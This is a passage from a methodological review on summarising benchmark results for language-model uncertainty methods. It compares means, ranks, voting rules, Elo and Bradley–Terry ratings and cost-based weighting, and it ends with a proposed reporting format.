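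The two results are compatible, because Chuang and colleagues set their cut-offs to pass a given share of questions to the larger model, not to catch a given share of errors. The cut-offs carried over because each model's confidence scores had nearly the same distribution on every dataset. But if a model is equally confident on a dataset where it gets 90% right and on one where it gets 30% right, the same score can't correspond to the same chance of error on both. The cut-off would control how many questions go to the larger model but leave many more errors on the second dataset. Chuang and colleagues also drew on 13 datasets at once, which should be safer than relying on one.

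A cut-off is much easier to reuse when the new questions come from the same dataset. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tests a method that stops a model partway through its reasoning if success looks unlikely. The study repeatedly split each test set in half, chose a cut-off on one half to abandon a target share of answers, and applied it to the other half. On average, the share abandoned was within 1.2 percentage points of the target in every setting.

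Studies that score the moved cut-off with F1 are harder to interpret. In *HalluScan* (2026), cut-offs from domains with many false answers reach an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. Only 5 of the 200 commonsense answers were false, compared with 186 of the 200 scientific answers. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.05 on the commonsense questions and 0.96 on the scientific ones, so the difference mostly reflects how common false answers are, as *HalluScan* also concludes.

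### A study that reports both kinds of curve

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with those of other models. Sampling one model misses errors that it repeats every time, but a different model may give another answer. Their baseline measures disagreement among one model's samples, and their "total uncertainty" measures how much those samples differ from the answers of all five models in the study. They tested both on ten tasks with 100 questions each.

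Because models often face varied tasks, Hamidieh and colleagues also pooled the answers of all models on all tasks. The pooled AUROC was 0.707 for the baseline and 0.746 for total uncertainty. They also plotted separate curves for each task and reported the AUROC for each combination of model and task.

Given their accuracy figures, a score that identified only which task a question came from would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.75, as high as total uncertainty's. About 95% of answers are correct on CoQA and the translation task, compared with less than 25% on the summarisation task. The pooled curve alone therefore can't show that total uncertainty detects errors within a task.

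When each of the 35 combinations of five models and seven question-answering datasets is scored separately, the mean AUROC is 0.650 for the baseline and 0.719 for total uncertainty, a gain of 0.069. The pooled gain is smaller, at 0.039, but the pooled figures include three more tasks. The gain varies by dataset, from 0.15 on HotpotQA to 0.02 on TruthfulQA.

Some studies that pool datasets don't make this check easy. For example, the overview chart in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) shows AUROC and PRR for all its datasets combined, with error bars for the variation between models. Differences in difficulty between the datasets can raise or lower every score in the chart.

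### Weights from a deployment's questions

A developer who knows what users ask can weight each dataset by the share of questions that resemble it, instead of weighting all datasets equally. If every question resembles either TriviaQA or CoQA, SPUQ has a higher weighted mean than SelfCheckGPT when more than 62% of the questions resemble TriviaQA, because SPUQ is 2.14 points better on TriviaQA and 3.46 points worse on CoQA.

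These weights suit a system with a separate cut-off for each kind of question. With one cut-off, the errors matter too, and they can be distributed very differently from the questions. Here is an invented mix, with GPT-5-mini's accuracy on each dataset:

| Resembles | Share of questions | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 70% | 95.6% | 34% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 88.8% | 25% |
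| HotpotQA | 10% | 62.4% | 41% |

Two fifths of the errors come from a tenth of the questions. No weighted average of the three AUROC values can fully account for this, because each value is calculated only from comparisons within a single dataset.

A more direct approach is to estimate the cost of using a cut-off *t*. With *q*<sub>d</sub> for the share of questions of type *d*, *c*<sub>w</sub> for the cost of showing a wrong answer and *c*<sub>r</sub> for the cost of withholding a correct one, the average cost per question is

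$$L(t) = \sum_d q_d\,\Big[c_w\,P_d(\text{wrong},\,u \le t) + c_r\,P_d(\text{correct},\,u > t)\Big]$$

The question shares are exactly the right weights here, because the cost is an average over questions. AUROC is an average over pairs.

Suppose that showing a wrong answer costs five times as much as withholding a correct one. With the best single cut-off for each, the two invented methods from the start of the section have these costs:

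| Mix of questions | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Method Y has the lower loss for the even mix, although its AUROC is 0.50 on both datasets and Method X's is 1.00. Method X has the lower loss when users ask mostly easy questions.

To calculate these costs, the developer needs to know each answer's score and whether it was correct, and the test questions have to resemble the ones users will ask. A company whose users ask about insurance policies can't assume that CoQA's short stories and news passages are close enough just because both tasks involve reading.

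A ranking that uses one company's weights shows which method is best for that company's users at one time. A general ranking has to serve readers whose questions and costs differ, so using those weights would make it more useful to that company and less useful to most others. Equal weights don't favour any particular company, but they represent a mix of questions that probably no system receives.

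## Ranks, Elo ratings and other alternatives to the mean

Two papers from 2022, one by Colombo and colleagues and *VOTE'N'RANK* by Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, introduced voting rules to language-model benchmarking as alternatives to the mean. Both treat each dataset as a voter and each system as a candidate. Other researchers have adapted chess ratings, or kept the scores and used a different type of average.

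The table applies seven rules to the AUROC values of Wang and Zhang's eleven sampling-based methods on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA:

| Rule | First | Second | Place of SPUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | SelfCheckGPT (78.28) | Deg (78.18) | 6 |
| Geometric mean | SelfCheckGPT (78.26) | Deg (78.16) | 6 |
| Median dataset | SPUQ (79.56) | EigV (78.74) | 1 |
| Worst dataset | SelfCheckGPT (76.29) | KLE (76.28) | 10 |
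| Largest shortfall from the best method | EigV (1.61) | Deg (2.02) | 7 |
| Average rank | SelfCheckGPT (2.67) | Deg (3.33) | 5 |
| Pairwise majority | SelfCheckGPT (beats 10) | Deg (beats 9) | 5 |

Five of the seven rules choose SelfCheckGPT, but this is weaker support than it looks. SelfCheckGPT ranks first on two of the three datasets, so any rule that follows the majority of datasets has to choose it. All seven rules also use the same scores, so an unlucky sample of questions or a mistaken judge affects them all. The agreement also doesn't make SelfCheckGPT the better choice for trivia, where SPUQ leads.

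### Geometric mean, median and worst dataset

The geometric mean multiplies a method's scores on the *D* datasets and takes the *D*th root:

$$G_m = \Big(\prod_{d=1}^{D} S_{m,d}\Big)^{1/D}$$

The geometric mean penalises uneven results. Scores of 60 and 100 have an ordinary mean of 80 but a geometric mean of 77.5. Multiplying every score on one dataset by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so a metric can't dominate just because its units are larger.

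The eleven methods' AUROC scores all lie between 70 and 81, so the geometric mean is at most 0.1 points below the ordinary mean and gives the same order. The geometric mean can fail for PRR, because PRR can be negative and two negative scores have a positive product.

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recomputed four language leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on its successor, SuperGLUE. On the other two leaderboards, XTREME and XGLUE, the systems' scores were further apart and the order stayed the same.

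The SuperGLUE result comes from a change of tasks, however. The leaderboard's ordinary mean covers eight tasks, while Shavrina and Malykh's geometric mean covers ten. The two extra tasks are diagnostic tests on which people did much better than the leading model, DeBERTa. People lead by 89.4 to 88.3 with an ordinary mean over all ten tasks, and DeBERTa still leads by 89.9 to 89.1 with a geometric mean over the original eight. The larger jump on GLUE may have the same cause.

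The median is the middle score, so it doesn't depend on how far above or below it the others are. With many datasets, this protects a ranking from one extreme result, but with three it discards the values of two. SPUQ has the highest median of the eleven, 79.56, which is its HotpotQA score. SPUQ would still rank first if its CoQA score fell to 50. The ranking changes if the median is taken over the twelve cells instead of the three datasets, with SelfCheckGPT first at 79.4 and SPUQ fifth at 77.5.

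Ranking methods by their worst dataset makes sense if poor performance on one kind of question would make a system unusable. But all eleven methods score lowest on CoQA, so this ranking is the same as the CoQA ranking, and the other two datasets have no effect on it. SelfCheckGPT ranks first by 0.01 points, although CoQA has the least certain AUROC values of the three datasets.

A variant separates hard datasets from weak methods. For each dataset, subtract the method's score from the best score that any method achieved there, and keep the largest of these shortfalls:

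$$L_m = \max_d\Big(\max_{m'} S_{m',d} - S_{m,d}\Big)$$

EigV now comes first. It is not the best method on any dataset, but it is never more than 1.6 points behind the best, whereas SelfCheckGPT falls 2.1 behind on TriviaQA. A cautious developer who doesn't know what users will ask might reasonably want a method that never falls far behind. But the shortfalls depend on the other methods in the comparison, and a new method with an excellent TriviaQA score would change all of them.

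### Average rank

Average rank replaces each score with the method's position on each dataset, then averages the positions. This discards the size of the gaps between methods, which is useful if the datasets have metrics that can't be added together. If there are no ties, average rank gives the same order as two other common rules, the Borda count (one point for every method beaten) and mean win rate (the average share of competitors beaten).

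*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used average ranks to compare 14 uncertainty methods for language models that grade students' work. Each model graded each answer five times, and the methods measured how much the grades or the written explanations disagreed. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 14 exam questions with three prompting strategies, ranked the methods within each combination and averaged the ranks.

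The entropy of the five grades had the best average rank by AUROC, 4.71. The share of grades that differed from the most common one was close behind at 4.82. A form of semantic entropy computed from the explanations came last at 9.95. This is plausible because grades form a short fixed list, and simple counting captures most of the disagreement.

Li and colleagues chose ranks because uncertainty values have different scales on different questions, and large values might otherwise dominate the average. Scale doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the uncertainty values. Differences in scale are a better reason to use ranks for another of their metrics, the average grading error after rejecting doubtful answers, because some questions have four possible grades and others five. But a reader can't tell from average ranks of 4.71 and 4.82 whether the two methods differ by a tenth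 of a point of AUROC or by five points. The average also hides that the rankings varied more between exam questions than between models or prompting strategies.

A more serious problem is that a third method can reverse the order of two others. Suppose that A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two. Then someone adds method C, which comes last on the first three datasets and between B and A on the other two:

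| Method | Rank on datasets 1–3 | Rank on datasets 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now ranks above A, although neither method's scores have changed and C is the worst of the three. A now drops two places instead of one in each of its two defeats.

This also happens in Wang and Zhang's results. SelfCheckGPT beats Deg in seven of the twelve cells, so it has the better average rank when only these two methods are ranked, but Deg is narrowly ahead when all eleven are included.

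Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard and added the rest one at a time. Under the Borda count, the existing order changed an average of 8.0 times in 28 additions on GLUE and 5.4 times in 20 on SuperGLUE. It never changed under the mean, because a system's mean depends only on its own scores.

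HELM, a large leaderboard for language models, first used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*. In 2025, a newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score. Its developers objected that win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with small differences in score.

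### Pairwise majority

Under pairwise majority, one method beats another if it scores higher on most of the datasets. A method that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner. Adding or removing a third method can't change the result between two others, and scores from different datasets don't need to be on a common scale.

SelfCheckGPT beats all ten of its competitors on at least two datasets. The remaining comparisons also give a consistent ranking, which matches the ranking by mean except that SPUQ moves above EigV and semantic entropy moves above SEU.

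It would take very little to break this order. If KLE's AUROC for GPT-5-mini on CoQA were 71.45 instead of 71.39, the top three methods would form a cycle:

- SelfCheckGPT beats Deg on HotpotQA and CoQA.
- Deg beats KLE on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.
- KLE beats SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA and CoQA.

A change of 0.06 points in one cell would then leave no winner. Counting the twelve cells separately doesn't produce a winner either, because SelfCheckGPT and SPUQ tie at six each.

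Colombo and colleagues give a similar example with three systems and six tasks, in which C beats B and B beats A, but A and C tie. Their solution is the Kemeny consensus, the order σ that disagrees least with the rankings σ<sub>d</sub> on the individual datasets:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{d} K(\sigma, \sigma_d)$$

*K* counts the pairs of systems that two rankings put in opposite order. The search becomes impractical for long lists, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it by adding up each system's ranks. With summed ranks, the order of two methods can again depend on how a third performs. Eleven methods have only about 40 million possible orders, so a computer could check them all.

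Rofin and colleagues offer eight voting rules and advise readers to choose one that suits their purpose. Plurality counts first places and is for someone who wants the best system on individual tasks. Their threshold rule favours the system with the fewest last places. Copeland and minimax choose the Condorcet winner if there is one and still produce a result if there isn't.

The same study also looks for task weights that would make a given system the Condorcet winner. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. Among the eleven uncertainty methods, SelfCheckGPT beats every other method when TriviaQA has less than half of the weight, and SPUQ does when TriviaQA has more than half. A developer can learn more from this than from a single winner, although it doesn't account for the size of the gaps between methods.

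### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each combination of dataset and model is a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. Every method starts with a rating of 1000. A computer repeatedly draws a random combination and two random methods, and then updates their ratings:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(s - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

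*E*<sub>A</sub> is the expected chance that A wins, *s* is 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise, and *K* scales each rating change. Ielanskyi and colleagues used *K* = 2 and 100,000 games. In the first game the expected chance is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1001 and the loser falls to 999. A method that leads by 400 points has an expected chance of 0.91 and gains only 0.18 points for a win.

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one that the method does better on a given combination. But a win by 0.01 points of AUROC counts as much as a win by 10 points.

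A Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning but fits all the ratings at once, so the order of the games doesn't affect the result. Elo ratings with *K* = 2, by contrast, still move up and down by roughly ten points after they have settled. If every method has a result in every cell and there are no ties, Bradley–Terry ratings always give the same order as average rank. For Wang and Zhang's eleven methods and twelve cells, Deg therefore comes first, about 14 points ahead of SelfCheckGPT. However, one rating per method can't describe every pair correctly. Deg's lead implies a 52% chance of beating SelfCheckGPT in a cell, but Deg did so in five of the twelve, or 42%.

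Ratings are more useful when results are missing. Two methods that were never tested on the same dataset can still be compared through opponents they share, which is not straightforward with average ranks. In Wang and Zhang's study, T3 and UF work only on multiple-choice questions, but an Elo system could still rank them against the free-text methods. That ranking would be a guess, even though the ratings look precise, because it assumes that a method which wins on multiple-choice questions is also likely to win on free text. SteerConf drops from first place on free text to the middle of the field on TruthfulQA, which makes that assumption doubtful.

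Ielanskyi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by publishing separate ratings. They rate methods on question answering, on writing under fixed constraints and on code, and again on recognising unanswerable questions and passages with shuffled words. They also separate base models from instruction-tuned ones. The ratings differ enough for them to conclude that no method is best everywhere:

- Eigenscore and the probability of the model's most likely answer seem to do well on code.
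- Adjusting for answer length makes methods worse almost everywhere, but it helps in recognising shuffled passages.
- Perplexity is above average for instruction-tuned models, yet it isn't the obvious choice for any single task.

The last result shows how an overall rating can recommend a method that nobody with a particular task would choose.

Elo ratings also only measure how methods compare with each other, so the average is always 1000, even if every method is useless. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore include random scores as one of the rated methods. Random scores received a high rating with base models, which shows that the real methods did poorly there.

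### What Arrow's theorem implies

Arrow's theorem, a result in economics about combining individual preferences, explains why no voting rule avoids all of these problems. It applies to rules that use only rankings and must produce one complete, consistent order from any rankings they receive. With three or more methods, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If one method ranks above another on every dataset, it also ranks above it overall.
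- The overall order of two methods depends only on how those two rank against each other on each dataset.
- No single dataset always decides the result.

Average rank breaks the second condition, as A, B and C showed. Pairwise majority meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of an order.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores and not just their order. The mean always produces a consistent order, adding a third method can't change the order of two others, and no single dataset determines the result. But it assumes that a point of AUROC on TriviaQA is worth the same as a point on CoQA. The theorem doesn't show whether that assumption is reasonable, so it isn't an argument against the mean.

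A table can still be free of contradictions despite the theorem. Pairwise majority orders the eleven methods consistently, though only narrowly. A developer who knows the mix of questions and how serious errors are also doesn't need a rule that works for all possible rankings.

### How easily each rule can be manipulated

A developer who wants a high rank can work on a few datasets and ignore the rest. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many datasets a developer would have to train a language model on for it to top a leaderboard. They assumed that training raises the score on a chosen dataset to 100% and changes nothing else.

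They calculated this number for every model on two leaderboards. One ranks 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other ranks 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table shows the number of datasets for the median model and the share of models that could reach the top with five datasets or fewer.

| Rule | MMLU, datasets needed | MMLU, five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard, datasets needed | BIG-Bench Hard, five or fewer |
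|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 14% | 13 | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 | 9% | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 5% | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 5% | 22 | 0.49% |

For a typical model, mean win rate is by far the hardest rule to manipulate. Its advantage is less clear for models already near the top, which have the most to gain. Pairwise majority does as well as mean win rate on MMLU and slightly better on BIG-Bench Hard.

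Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they could compute the exact answer for both leaderboards with standard software.

Semantic entropy has the second-lowest mean of the eleven uncertainty methods, but by the same calculation, a gain of 6.6 points on any one dataset would put it first. Under average rank, even a perfect AUROC on two of the three datasets would not put it first. A developer could look for a 6.6-point gain by trying different prompts, numbers of samples or similarity models on the test questions. Average rank rewards this less, but it also gives less credit to a method that really is much better on one kind of question.

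Colombo and colleagues found a similar advantage for ranks in a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, where they reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to make the mean put more than three quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. A two-stage ranking, which ranks the systems on every test example and then combines the results, got that many pairs wrong only when 10 or 11 tasks were reversed. The simulation favours ranks, because the scores on the reversed tasks were usually more spread out than those on the others. The two-stage method can't be used with AUROC, because a single question has no AUROC.

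### A format for reporting results

A comparison of uncertainty methods should start with the individual cells. This example shows SelfCheckGPT on two of Wang and Zhang's four models. The accuracies and error counts are estimates from their results with similar prompts, and the intervals come from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

| Type of question | Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of 500 | AUROC (95% interval) | Lead over SPUQ |
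|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Qwen3-4B | 49% | 257 | 83.8 (80–87) | 0.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | GPT-5-mini | 89% | 56 | 72.4 (65–80) | −6.1 |
| Several steps (HotpotQA) | Qwen3-4B | 26% | 370 | 79.8 (76–84) | 3.6 |
| Several steps (HotpotQA) | GPT-5-mini | 62% | 188 | 79.1 (75–83) | −1.7 |
| Reading (CoQA) | Qwen3-4B | 82% | 89 | 76.7 (71–83) | 6.2 |
| Reading (CoQA) | GPT-5-mini | 95% | 27 | 73.6 (63–85) | 2.0 |

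Readers can use the accuracy and the error count to judge how far to trust each AUROC. Each lead also needs a confidence interval from a paired bootstrap. The full table of 24 methods and 16 cells would be long, but it can go in an appendix or a data file.

Papers should next report an average for each type of question. A comparison with three trivia datasets and one reading dataset should give one average for trivia and one for reading, so that readers can see how each method does on reading. Papers should also state whether the model received supporting passages.

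The authors should then report which method wins when each dataset is left out in turn. One line is enough, such as "SPUQ without CoQA, Deg without HotpotQA, SelfCheckGPT without TriviaQA".

A single summary can follow, with its purpose next to it:

| Purpose | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| Choosing one method for an even mix of question types, with a separate cut-off for each type | Mean AUROC |
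| Avoiding a method that does badly on any one type | Largest shortfall from the best method |
| Combining metrics that have no common scale | Average rank, with the list of methods fixed in advance |
| Comparing methods that researchers tested on partly different datasets | Bradley–Terry ratings, separately for each type |
| Running one system with a single cut-off | Expected cost on that system's own mix of questions |

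The authors should choose the purpose and the rule before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick SelfCheckGPT, SPUQ or EigV as the winner from the same eleven rows and give a sensible reason for each.
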